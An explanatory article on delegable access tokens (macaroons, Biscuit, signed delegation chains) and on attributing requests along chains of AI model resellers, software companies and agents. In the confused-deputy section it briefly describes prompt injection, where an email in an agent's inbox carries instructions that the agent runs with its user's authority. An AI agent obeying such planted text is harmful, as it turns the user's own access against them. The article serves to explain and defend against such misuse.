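# Delegable capability tokens and attribution of use along AI access chains

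## How access to AI models and chips is passed on

A capability token is a hard-to-forge digital credential that itself carries the authority to do specified things, such as sending requests to an AI model, running a software tool or using a set of computer chips. (AI developers also call the units of text that a model processes "tokens". Here those are called "text tokens", and "token" alone always means an access credential.) Some designs let the holder make a narrower version of the token and give it to someone else, who can narrow it again and pass it on. The idea comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s. It matters for AI because access to models and chips is now often passed on several times before anyone uses it.

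An access chain is the sequence of parties through which access to AI models or chips passes, from the provider to the final user. When a request arrives from the far end of the chain, the provider may want to know whether the request stayed within the authority that somebody granted, and which person or organisation caused it. Identifying that person or organisation is called attribution of use. A valid credential can prove that a request was allowed without proving who caused it.

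### Who is in the chain, and what each party sees

The chain for a model starts with its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access directly through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Anthropic also supplies its Claude models to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs them for its own customers through its Bedrock service. Resellers and aggregators come next. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers one account for models from many companies. A software company may build an application on that account. The requests may then come from the company's staff, a contractor, a paying customer or an AI agent (a program in which a model plans a task and calls tools to carry it out).

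Each party sees its direct customer and usually not much beyond. On Bedrock, AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that its own Bedrock team runs. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs, or to customers' prompts and the models' answers. Who can see a request is partly a matter of commercial policy, and AWS's policy changed within months. As of October 2026, its *Data retention* page listed two models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for which the developer requires human review as a condition of access. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but does not share them with the developer. In June, an earlier version of the page had made access to certain models conditional on a setting that let AWS share customers' data with the developer.

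A company that buys model access through an aggregator such as OpenRouter can attach an identifier for each of its end users. OpenRouter uses this to create a hashed identity before it sends the request upstream, so the model's provider never gets the raw identifier. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a piece of data but nobody can feasibly reverse. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking* page, if the company attaches no identifiers, all its requests share one account-level identity upstream, and one user's misconduct can lead a provider to block the whole account.

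OpenAI asks its direct customers for something similar. Its "safety identifier" is a string that the application company chooses for each user, preferably a hash of the username or email address. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and it accepts a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. The identifiers let OpenAI block one misbehaving user without blocking the rest of the organisation. But OpenAI's *Safety checks* also tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The identifier is tied to an account, and it can be traced to a person only if the application company has linked that account to one.

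Computing power moves along similar chains, from a chip owner through a data centre or cloud company to whoever rents the machines. When the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a new rule in November 2026, it warned that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American chips through data centres outside the restricted countries (BIS, 2026). According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, an operator has to find out which company its tenant belongs to or is acting for, which it can't learn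 from the tenant's login.

### Keys, lists and capabilities

The most familiar credential in these chains is the API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Customers who upload their key to a third-party tool give the tool's developer access to their account.

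An API key is a bearer token. The standard definition comes from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of a widely used family of standards for granting programs limited access. Under this definition, any holder of a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Two people with the same key therefore look the same to the server. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* warns that one type of Google key obscures the end user's identity in audit logs, so a company that wants to track individuals should give each of them separate credentials.

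Permissions can be recorded with the resource or with the user. An access control list stays with the resource and names everyone who may use it. The user holds a capability, which both identifies the resource and gives its holder the right to use it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued that the two systems stop being equivalent once permissions start to change. Both can represent the same table of users and resources, which the first stores by column and the second by row. But only someone with the power to edit an access control list can change it, and the list needs an up-to-date name for everybody on it. The holder of a capability can pass it on without changing any list. This matters in an access chain because a model's provider has no name for a contractor three steps away and so cannot put that contractor on a list.

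Miller and colleagues also pointed out that people use the word "capability" for different things. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to another program that it can already reach, so the system's designer can confine the capability. In the model they call "capabilities as keys", the holder can copy the credential for anyone, like a door key. They put SPKI, a system of signed certificates, in that group. The tokens in AI access chains belong there too, because the issuer has no control over where copies go. Even under stricter designs, a willing holder can still let others use the credential.

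A holder who wants to be able to take access back can hand out a forwarder, which passes messages to the real resource until the holder switches it off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone the recipient shared the access with. A reseller's server can work this way, as can a relay, a server that forwards other people's requests through accounts or credentials it holds. The drawback is that the resource can identify only the forwarder as the source of a request.

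Few people want to pass on all the access they hold. Attenuation means deriving a new token with the same authority as the original or less. Existing services provide part of this through administrative controls. OpenRouter's *Management API Keys* describes credentials that let a company create a separate key for each customer and track its use. OpenRouter also lets the company set a dollar limit on a key that resets daily, weekly or monthly. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* describes API keys that belong to a single workspace, where an administrator can set rate limits for each model. In both systems, the issuer stores the limits in its own records. A customer with an ordinary key cannot derive a narrower key from it; someone with administrative rights has to have the issuer create one. An attenuable token contains its own restrictions, and its holder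 can add more without contacting the issuer.

This only works if the server can detect tampering, because otherwise a holder would just delete the expiry date. Jones and Hardt recommend either of two protections:

- A message authentication code is a short tag, computed from a message and a secret key, with which anyone who has the same secret can check that nobody altered the message.
- A public-key signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

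Signatures are more useful than message authentication codes for attribution because they show an outsider which private key was used. Anyone who can check a message authentication code could also have made it, so an outsider cannot tell from the code which of the two parties did.

### Proof of possession

Signatures also offer a remedy for the main weakness of bearer tokens. The issuer names a public key in the token, and whoever presents the token must then show control of the matching private key. Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig (2016), in *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, specified how to name the key in one common token format. A later standard, from Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, applies the idea to ordinary web requests:

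1. The client program has a key pair. When it asks for a token, it signs a short proof with the private key.
2. The issuing server binds the token to the public key.
3. For every later request the client signs a fresh proof. This covers the request's method and address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, plus an unpredictable value if the server supplied one.
4. The receiving server checks the signature, checks that the proof matches both the token and the key named for it, and refuses the request if any of this fails.

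With DPoP, a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Fett and colleagues write that a valid proof demonstrates possession of a key, and that DPoP is not a method of client authentication. Malicious code running in the client's own web page can have the browser sign proofs that the server will accept, even if the code cannot extract the key.

The signature also does not cover the request body, which for an AI model would normally contain the prompt. Unless the operator extends the proof to cover the body, a stored proof can show that a key was used to call a certain address at a certain time, but not what the request contained.

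### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate access to a file can end up using that access for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

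Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but could not specify which one it was using. Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient because a program exercises it without selecting it. The Tymshare programmers first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Capabilities remove the problem because the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give it one.

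AI agents are in much the same position as the compiler. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. They arrange the parties in five layers, from the human user at the top through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tools at the bottom. Text from the bottom layer can steer the agent. An inbox is one such tool, and an email in it may contain instructions that the agent may carry out with its user's authority. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A narrow capability limits the damage, because the agent can use only the authority it has, but the capability does not show who wrote the email.

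### One chain, four questions

Suppose a provider, P, runs several AI models and grants a reseller, R, access to them. R grants part of that access to a software company, S, and S grants part of its own access to an AI agent that belongs to a contractor, C.

| Grant | Requests | Further limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P to R | 100,000 a month | none |
| R to S | 20,000 | one model only |
| S to C's agent | 1,000 | the same model, until Friday |

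P is the root issuer, the party that creates the first token and sets the limit for everything below it. P's server is the enforcement point, which checks each token and allows or refuses the request. The server can easily check the model and the expiry date by comparing them with the request and the clock. Quantities are harder to check because somebody has to keep a running count. Making each grant narrower than the one above it is not enough, since R could make six grants of 20,000, each within its own limit of 100,000, and promise 120,000 in total.

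On Wednesday a request reaches P with the token that S gave to C's agent. There are four things one could ask about it:

1. Was it within the granted authority?
2. Through which keys did the authority pass?
3. Which key made the request?
4. Who controlled that key, and for whom were they acting?

P can use the token, the clock and the counters to decide whether the request was within the granted authority, without knowing anyone's name. To trace the keys through which the authority passed, P needs a delegation record, which is evidence in a token or a log of which party passed which authority to whom. If R issues S a key from its own database and forwards the traffic, P sees only R. If every party signs the grant it makes, and the signed grants travel with the request, P can read every public key in the chain down to C's agent. A proof of possession identifies the key that made the request,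 but a plain bearer token gives P only a string that anyone might have copied.

P may be unable to tell who controlled the key or for whom it was used. C's agent may have been doing the job that S hired C to do, or working for another client of C's. S may have generated the agent's key pair, kept a copy and sent the request itself. A thief may have taken both the token and the key from C's laptop, or a planted email may have misled the agent. In all of these cases, P can receive the same grants and a valid signature from the same key. When the data is identical, no check P runs on it can tell the cases apart, however strong the cryptography.

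A sender can also be known but lack authority. If C's agent sends a request on Saturday, everyone involved may know whose it is, and P should still refuse it.

So evidence about who was behind the key has to come from outside the token. It might be the contract between S and C, an identity check when S handed over the credential, logs from C's machine, or a payment. OpenAI advises that application companies should generally have users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. Both measures would produce such evidence. Connecting any of this evidence to a particular request requires a further assumption. For example, special hardware can keep a private key from leaving one device, but the signature then identifies the device, not the person using it. Whom a person was acting for depends on instructions and agreements, some of which may never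 have been on a computer.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably make agents' consequential actions traceable to a human, keep those actions within what that human delegated, and let people contest them afterwards. In the example, S and C hold most of the evidence that would trace Wednesday's request to a human. P has no contract with either, so it would have to ask R, and R would have to ask S.

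## Macaroons and Biscuit: tokens a holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed the design as an improvement on browser cookies and other bearer tokens. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that a request must meet, such as an expiry time or the name of a permitted model. Biscuit, a later design, also lets holders add restrictions but uses public-key signatures instead of macaroons' shared secret.

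### A chain of tags

The issuer of a macaroon starts with a secret root key and a random identifier. It combines them with HMAC, a standard way to compute a message authentication code from a hash function, and the result is the first tag. Anyone who holds the token can add a caveat by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

- t0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
- t1 = HMAC(t0, caveat 1)
- t2 = HMAC(t1, caveat 2)

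The token contains the identifier, the text of every caveat, and only the most recent tag. In the earlier example, the grants from the provider P through the reseller R and the software company S to C's agent would look like this:

| Who adds it | Text | New tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | random identifier | t0 |
| P | at most 100,000 requests a month | t1 |
| R | at most 20,000 requests | t2 |
| R | model M only | t3 |
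| S | at most 1,000 requests | t4 |
| S | before the end of Friday | t5 |

R receives a token that ends in t1, S receives one that ends in t3, and C's agent receives one that ends in t5. When the agent sends a request, P looks up the root key for the token's identifier, recomputes all six tags in order and compares the last one with t5. If they match, nobody has altered or deleted a caveat since P issued the token. P then tests every caveat against the request and refuses the request if any caveat fails.

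C's agent can add a sixth caveat because it has t5. To remove the Friday deadline it would need t4, which S used as the key to compute t5, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from an HMAC result to its key. Adding a looser caveat, such as "at most 50,000 requests", has no effect because the limit of 1,000 still applies. S still has the token that ends in t3, so it can make a version without the deadline at any time. López-Alt studied these constructions formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), and according to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs cover three of them.

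The design leaves the meaning of caveats to each service, so a token can allow more than intended. A macaroon with no caveats has no limits, so the server should refuse it. Birgisson and colleagues gave the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a "delete" operation. Old tokens may have no caveat about operations, because there was nothing to restrict when they were issued, and could therefore allow deletion. Similarly, R's token has no caveat about models, so it would cover any model that P released later unless P's server refused new models by default.

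### Third-party caveats

P can check the model and the time itself. It may have no way to check whether C has logged in to some other company's system. For conditions like this S can add a third-party caveat, which obliges whoever uses the token to bring proof from another service. The terms "ticket" and "challenge" below come from Thomas Ptacek's *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024), which describes the macaroons in use at the cloud hosting company Fly.io. Suppose S wants the token to work only if a login service, L, confirms that the user is C:

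1. S picks a fresh random key for this caveat and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token. The ticket is a copy that only L can read, together with the condition "the user is C". The challenge is a copy that S encrypts with the token's current tag.
2. C's agent sends the ticket to L. If C has logged in, L creates a second, smaller macaroon with the caveat's key as its root key. This is the discharge macaroon. L can add caveats to it, for example an expiry time five minutes away.
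3. C's agent binds the discharge to the main token, for example by hashing their tags together, and sends both to P. The binding stops a dishonest server from reusing a discharge that it receives.
4. P recomputes the main token's tags. When it reaches the third-party caveat, it already has the tag that decrypts the challenge, so it can recover the key and check the discharge.

P needs no agreement with L and does not have to learn C's name. Birgisson and colleagues considered this a benefit because it protects the user's privacy. It also affects attribution, since L's log records who logged in but P's log may not.

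The discharge also does not prove to an outsider that L checked C's login. S chose the caveat's key, so S could have made the discharge itself, and so could P once it had recovered the key. This is harmless for access control, since S already has a token without the login condition, but an outsider would have to ask L whether it checked the login.

Third-party caveats can also create records of a token's use. Ptacek describes one that points to a "canary" service, which produces a notice roughly every time someone uses the token, though a client can reuse a discharge without triggering a new notice until the discharge expires. Fly.io uses third-party caveats for login. Its ordinary macaroons specify what the holder may do, but they work only with a discharge from the company's login service. Ptacek says this requirement makes them almost safe to email. A caveat can also require a message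 signed with a particular private key, which would give a macaroon the proof of possession that bearer tokens lack.

### Biscuit

Biscuit originated at the cloud company Clever Cloud, which presented it in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) as combining features of macaroons and signed web tokens. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit as an open-source project and lists version 6.0.0 as released in June 2025.

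A Biscuit token is a list of blocks, each with its own signature. Biscuit's specification describes a procedure that works as follows for P, R and S:

1. P writes the authority block, which contains the basic rights. It generates a fresh key pair (call it pair 1), and signs the block and public key 1 with its root private key. It gives R the token with private key 1 inside.
2. R writes a block of restrictions and generates pair 2. It signs the block and public key 2 with private key 1, then replaces private key 1 in the token with private key 2.
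3. S does the same with private key 2 and a new pair 3, and gives the result to C's agent.
4. To verify the token, a server checks P's signature with the root public key, R's with public key 1 and S's with public key 2. It also checks that the private key in the token matches public key 3.

C's agent can't remove S's block without private key 2, which S did not pass on. It can add a block with private key 3. S can prevent that by sealing the token, which means replacing private key 3 with a final signature. Nobody can add blocks to a sealed token, though anyone who has a copy can still use it.

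Birgisson and colleagues had already outlined a similar public-key version, but they thought it might be too slow. On their 2.33 GHz server, an HMAC took about 3 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458, and one processor core could generate at most 18 RSA key pairs a second. Biscuit uses elliptic-curve keys, which take much less computation to generate. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built a format for AI agents on top of Biscuit and measured verification times under a millisecond for tokens with five levels of delegation, with each level adding 340 to 380 bytes. AI requests usually take far longer than a millisecond to answer, so speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid public-key tokens for them.

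Holders write restrictions in a variant of Datalog, a language of facts and rules. P's authority block might contain the facts `right("m")` and `right("n")`, for two models. R's block would contain `check if model("m")`, and S's would contain `check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-12T00:00:00Z`. For each request, the server supplies facts about what the client is asking for and the current time. It allows the request only if the facts satisfy every check and the server's own policy, which might require the token to contain a right to the requested model.

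By default, a holder cannot gain a right by adding a block with a new fact, `right("o")`, because the server's policy can only use facts from the authority block and from the server itself. The macaroon design leaves the caveat language open, but caveats are commonly simple pairs of names and values, which Prakash considers too limited for conditional policies. Biscuit adds a single language with the same meaning in every implementation. Fly.io instead wrote its own macaroon library, because the existing public one treated caveats as untyped data and Ptacek's team wanted them to be unambiguous.

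Biscuit's counterpart to a discharge is the third-party block. A holder sends L the token's most recent public key, and L signs a block with its own long-term private key, without needing to see the token. Because L's signature also covers the public key it was sent, nobody can move the block to another token. A check elsewhere in the token can accept facts only from blocks with L's signature. Neither S nor P could have made this signature, so anyone who knows L's public key can confirm that L's key signed the statement about C, which a macaroon's discharge does not allow.

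The request to L used to contain a list of other public keys from the token. Miggo's *CVE 2024 41949* explains how a malicious user could forge such a request and trick L into writing a block that trusted the wrong key. The specification now requires that list to be empty.

### Who can verify and who could forge

Macaroons share the drawback of all message authentication codes. As Ptacek puts it, "If you can verify a Macaroon, you can generate one." Fly.io didn't want all of its thousands of servers to be able to generate tokens, so it put the root keys on a small, isolated service that checks the tags, and lets other servers check the caveats.

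Those servers do not have to contact the isolated service every time. Once a server has cached a verified macaroon, it can use that macaroon's last tag to check any token derived from it. Ptacek's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) reports that Fly.io's servers handle over 98% of verifications from such a cache. A thief who broke into one of these servers could use the cached tokens or derive narrower ones, but could not create new tokens from scratch.

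With Biscuit, any server that has the root public key can verify a token, and this gives it no power to create one.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can verify a token from the root | holders of the secret root key | anyone with the root public key |
| Who can create a root token | everyone who can verify from the root | the holder of the root private key |
| Who could have added a given restriction | the issuer, or anyone who held the token before that point | the same |
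| What the record shows | an ordered list of restrictions | an ordered list of blocks, with a fresh key for each |

The third row shows where both designs fall short as delegation records. R could have written all four of the later caveats in the macaroon that C's agent uses, and the token would have been bit-for-bit identical to the one S made, because HMAC gives the same output for the same key and text regardless of who computes it. R could add the words "granted to S", but they would only be text, and any later holder could add a similar note that was false.

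A valid signature made with private key 1 in a Biscuit doesn't show who signed the block. P generated that key and then gave it to R, so the signature could come from P, from R, or from someone who stole R's token. The number of blocks doesn't show how many parties held the token either, because one party can add several blocks or pass the token on without adding any. And because every block has a fresh key, two tokens that R has narrowed share no key that would connect them to R.

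A party can fill the gap by also signing its block with a long-term key, as L does with a third-party block. P could require this in its policy. It would then know that R's key had approved that particular block in that particular token, if it could tell which key was R's. Biscuit does not provide a way to do that. The documentation of its reference library says that Biscuit is not an authentication protocol, and Prakash lists the lack of any way to connect keys to identities among the gaps that an agent protocol has to fill.

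In SPKI, the older system of signed certificates, by contrast, each certificate contains the recipient's public key, a validity period and a set of rights, and the delegator signs it with their own private key. A chain of certificates therefore shows which key delegated to which. UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), a newer, related system, also chains signed tokens between parties with their own identifiers. Birgisson and colleagues conceded that macaroons had no real advantage over systems like SPKI apart from efficiency and ease of adoption. They also thought that long-lived, linkable identities had held back the adoption of such certificates and could harm users' privacy. P would want the same long-lived keys for attribution, so a design that makes tracing easy will also make it easier to link a user's activities across services.

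### Quotas and sibling tokens

S can promise more requests than it has, as R does with its six grants of 20,000. Suppose S derives two tokens, A and B, each with a limit of 15,000, from its own grant of 20,000. Both pass when P checks them separately.

Say that the holder of A makes 12,000 requests and the holder of B makes 8,000. Neither has reached 15,000, but together they have used all of S's 20,000. P has to refuse the next request from either holder, and can do so only if it has counted both holders' requests against the token A and B came from. No caveat can enforce the shared limit by itself, because A and B are separate pieces of data and using one does not change the other.

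So P has to keep counters. When a request arrives with A, P adds one to the counts for A, S's grant and R's grant, and refuses the request if any of the three has already reached its limit. P can use the tags to label the counters. Both tokens share every tag up to t3, so P can keep the count for S's grant under t2, the tag for the caveat "at most 20,000 requests". But if R gives another customer 20,000 requests in an identically worded caveat, that customer's token will have the same t2, and P will count the two grants as one. R can avoid this by putting a unique ID in each caveat. In Biscuit, the fresh keys make every block's signature different, so P can use the signatures as labels.

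Biscuit's documentation includes a check that passes only if a user's credit is above zero, but the token does not contain the fact giving that credit, so in this example P's server would have to supply it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an Internet-Draft for agent tokens, requires that a child token's maximum not exceed its parent's. The draft states that the format does not limit how many children a parent can have, and leaves any such limit to the infrastructure that issues the tokens.

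Having to keep a common count takes away part of Biscuit's advantage. Two of P's servers on different continents can each verify A and B with the root public key, without contacting each other. To enforce the quota of 20,000, they have to either share a counter, which slows them down, or split the quota in advance. If each server gets 10,000, one may start refusing requests while the other still has thousands left.

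The 15,000 in A is a ceiling, not a reservation. How much of it the holder can use depends on what S has issued to others, which the holder cannot learn from A.

### Revocation and leaked tokens

Deriving a narrower token does not cancel the broader one, and every copy stays valid until it expires or the issuer blocks it. Birgisson and colleagues suggested giving tokens very short lifetimes and adding third-party caveats that require a fresh discharge from a revocation service. Operators of deployed systems have mostly relied on a database for revocation.

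At Fly.io, each macaroon begins with a random identifier. To revoke a macaroon, the company adds its identifier to a list, which blocks the original and every token derived from it. Fly.io may do this whenever a customer logs out, so revocation has to work reliably. Most servers verify tokens from a cache, so they regularly poll the central service for new revocations and delete the affected entries. A server that loses contact for too long discards its whole cache.

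In an access chain, this would revoke too much, because all the tokens that R, S and C's agent hold begin with the same identifier. If C's token leaked and P blocked that identifier, P would cut off R and all of R's customers. P recomputes every tag anyway, so it could block t5 instead, which would stop C's token and anything derived from it. Biscuit has a standard way to do this. Every block's signature serves as its revocation identifier, so P can block S's grant to C's agent and leave the rest alone. P still needs to store the revocation list and send it to every server that checks tokens.

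Lightning Labs, which makes software for a Bitcoin payment network, documents an even cruder way to revoke a macaroon. The operator deletes the macaroon's root key, which also invalidates every other macaroon made with that key. The company recommends putting a user identifier in each macaroon to make revocation easier.

PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages, has the most extensive public record of leaked macaroons. Developers upload packages to it with macaroon tokens. Every token starts with "pypi-", so scanning software can find it easily. GitHub (2021) announced that it would check every change to a public code repository for these tokens and forward any it found to PyPI, which would disable them and tell their owners. PyPI (2023) reported that this often takes only seconds. Under PyPI's *Secret reporting API*, a report must include the public address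 where the token appeared.

Some leaked PyPI tokens escape automatic revocation. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, collected 3,714 distinct PyPI tokens from public sources. Because a macaroon's caveats can be read without the root key, the company could sort the tokens by their restrictions. It found that 2,444 were limited to one user's account, 740 were limited to particular projects, and 339 had no real restriction. To test which still worked, GitGuardian used them to send PyPI deliberately broken packages. PyPI rejected all the packages, but the error code depended on whether the token was valid, and 62 tokens were still valid. Most of these had first leaked in 2024, when automatic revocation was already in place, and GitGuardian suspects that GitHub's scanner misses some types of file or location.

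GitGuardian then tried to work out what the 62 tokens could affect. It identified 16 packages from the caveats and the repositories where the tokens had appeared. PyPI used its own records to connect the same tokens to 125 projects with about 25,000 downloads a month. It revoked the tokens and notified the users. An outsider could learn only a small part of what the tokens could affect from the caveats alone, and PyPI needed its account database to find the rest. That database cannot identify everyone who copied a token while it was public.

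Fly.io has gone further with tracing. Some of its programs need tokens that work without a human login, so a central service checks that the user has authenticated, then removes the login caveat and the expiry date from the user's token. Fly.io's software then adds a caveat that ties the new token to one machine. According to Ptacek, every token in production is traceable in some way to a valid token that a user submitted, and the company keeps a permanent audit log of token operations. This works because Fly.io issues the tokens, runs the service that verifies them and keeps the log. In the example, P would do all three, but S and C would still narrow tokens on their own computers, where P keeps no log.

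Ptacek also found that Fly.io's customers rarely narrow their tokens, while the company's own software narrows tokens much more often. This gives some reason to doubt that resellers and contractors will limit what they pass on simply because the format allows it.

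## Signed delegation chains for AI agents

In a signed delegation chain, each token names the public key of the party that may use it, and that party signs the next token with the matching private key. Like SPKI certificates, and unlike macaroons or Biscuit tokens, the chain shows which key passed authority to which. Several formats for such chains appeared in 2026, mostly for AI agents that give parts of a task to other agents.

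In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argued that an agent should not give its own API keys or open sessions to the agents that help it, because doing so would give those agents more access than they need. The researchers proposed "Delegation Capability Tokens" based on macaroons or Biscuit. For example, an agent with access to a Google Drive account could give a helper a read-only token for one folder, and the helper could restrict the token further before passing it on. The researchers meant the proposal as an illustration and did not specify a format.

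*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies one in 66 pages. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. In June the IETF's tracker listed the draft as an individual submission, so it had no IETF endorsement. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, a company that supplies software for these tokens. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and version 01 is due to lapse on 17 December 2026. A rival draft from September still cites that version.

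### Six rules for a chain

In the earlier example, P would sign a token that names R's public key, R would sign one that names S's, and S would sign one that names the key of C's agent. Each party generates its own key pair and gives only the public key to the party above it, whereas in Biscuit each holder receives a private key that someone else generated. Niyikiza wrote the draft for software tools, so suppose that P offers its models through a tool called `generate`, which takes a model name and a prompt.

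| Token | Signed by | Names the key of | Allows | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root token | P | R | `generate` with any arguments | 31 December |
| S's token | R | S | `generate` with model M and any prompt | 31 December |
| Agent's token | S | C's agent | the same | end of Friday |

P must refuse any chain that breaks one of six rules, which Niyikiza calls invariants:

1. Delegation authority: the key named in a token must have signed the next token.
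2. Depth: each token's depth is one more than its parent's, and cannot exceed the maximum that the root issuer set. Later holders can lower the maximum but not raise it.
3. Lifetime: a token cannot expire after its parent or have an earlier issue date.
4. Capability: a token can allow only tools that its parent allows, with restrictions on their arguments that are at least as strict.
5. Linkage: each token after the first contains a hash of its parent.
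6. Proof of possession: whoever presents the chain signs each request with the private key that matches the last token.

The capability rule is the most complicated. A server that receives a macaroon tests each restriction against the request, but here P also has to compare the child's restrictions with the parent's. The rule is that C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C(T) is the set of all calls that a token T allows. P can't list every possible call, so it compares the two tokens one argument at a time. A child's restriction is acceptable if every value that satisfies it would also satisfy the parent's. For example, if the parent allows models M and N, a child that allows only M is acceptable. The draft defines nine types of restriction, and P must refuse any pairing that the rules do not explicitly permit.

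A token that restricts one argument of a tool must also list every other argument the tool may receive. When R limits S to model M, it must therefore list the prompt too, with a "wildcard" that permits any text. S must then keep exactly these two arguments. S could replace the wildcard with a list of approved prompts, but it could not add a limit on answer length, because R's token has no argument for that.

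Niyikiza says the other five rules apply well-established techniques and the capability rule is new. Its formal verification is unfinished, but an automated search through small cases, with up to eight restrictions and eight values, found no way for a child to gain authority. None of the six rules counts requests, so P still needs shared counters for the quotas.

### From a request to a decision

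On Wednesday, C's agent asks model M to answer a prompt. It sends P the three tokens and a new proof, which it has signed with its own private key. P then does the following:

1. It checks that the tokens are not too large and that no two have the same ID.
2. It checks the root token's signature with its own public key. It also confirms that the token has depth 0, contains no parent hash and has not expired.
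3. It reads R's public key from the root token and uses it to check the signature on S's token. It then compares the two tokens' depths, dates, tools, restrictions and hash.
4. It reads S's public key from S's token and checks the agent's token in the same way.
5. It compares the request with the agent's token. The tool must be `generate`, the model must be M, there must be a prompt, and there can be no other arguments. P does not need to test the request against the two earlier tokens, because it has already established that the agent's token is no broader.
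6. It reads the agent's public key from the agent's token and checks the signature on the proof. The proof must contain the ID of the agent's token, the name of the tool and the same arguments as the request, and its timestamp should be within about 30 seconds of P's clock.

If all these checks pass, P allows the request without having to contact R or S. As with Biscuit, another company's server could make the same checks with only P's public key.

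The proof covers the arguments, which here include the prompt. A DPoP proof covers the address of a request but not its body. If P keeps the chain and the proof, it can later show what was requested of the model and which key was used.

Someone who intercepts a request could resend it for about a minute, while its timestamp is still acceptable. To prevent this, P has to store the ID of every recent proof, and if P has several servers, they have to share those IDs. The draft requires this for calls that have side effects or can't be undone. So a server can verify a chain offline, but it can't fully protect against repeated requests that way.

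### Why each token contains a hash of its parent

Suppose S has two grants from R, one for work on a hospital's website and one for an advertising campaign. Both grants name the same key and allow the same model. S derives the agent's token from the advertising grant.

Without a parent hash, C's agent could present its token with the hospital grant instead of the advertising grant. S's signature would still be valid, because both grants name S's key, and the depths, dates and restrictions would also fit. The agent would gain no extra access, but P would record its requests under the wrong grant, and R might then bill the hospital project for them. If P later cancelled the advertising grant, the agent could continue under the hospital grant.

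The hash prevents this. S's software computes it from the exact text of the advertising grant that R signed and puts it in the agent's token. Every token has its own ID, so the two grants have different hashes even if they are otherwise identical. When P receives the hospital grant with the agent's token, it hashes that grant, finds that the result does not match the hash in the agent's token, and refuses the request.

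S can still derive the agent's token from the hospital grant and then use the token for advertising. The hash proves which grant S chose, but P must trust S about which project the work was for.

### From keys to organisations

Every key in an accepted chain has signed something. P's key signed the root token, R's key signed the second token, S's key signed the third, and the agent's key signed the proof. R could have written every caveat in the earlier macaroon by itself, but it cannot produce the third token of this chain without S's private key.

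R could, however, generate its own key pair and present it as a customer's. The tokens contain no names that P could check. Niyikiza left out OAuth's usual field for a token's subject because any delegating party could put anything there. The draft leaves whoever deploys the system to find out which person or organisation a key belongs to. One company may also appear as several keys, since a holder can pass its full authority to a new key, for example when it starts another process. P therefore cannot tell how many organisations are in a chain by counting its keys.

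A reseller may want to hide its customers from P. The tokens are signed but not encrypted, so P can read R's restrictions on each customer and recognise a customer's key when it reappears. C's agent can read the terms of P's grant to R, because it has to send the whole chain with every request. R can prevent both by acting as a relay and signing the proofs for its customers' requests with its own key. P then receives a valid one-token chain, with no sign that S exists. The six rules limit what R can pass on, but they can't make R reveal that it has passed anything on.

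Customers can also become invisible in the same way unintentionally. If P sets the maximum depth too low, S cannot derive a token for C's agent and may let the agent use S's own token instead. Niyikiza warns that tight limits create pressure to reuse broader tokens, and advises root issuers to leave some margin.

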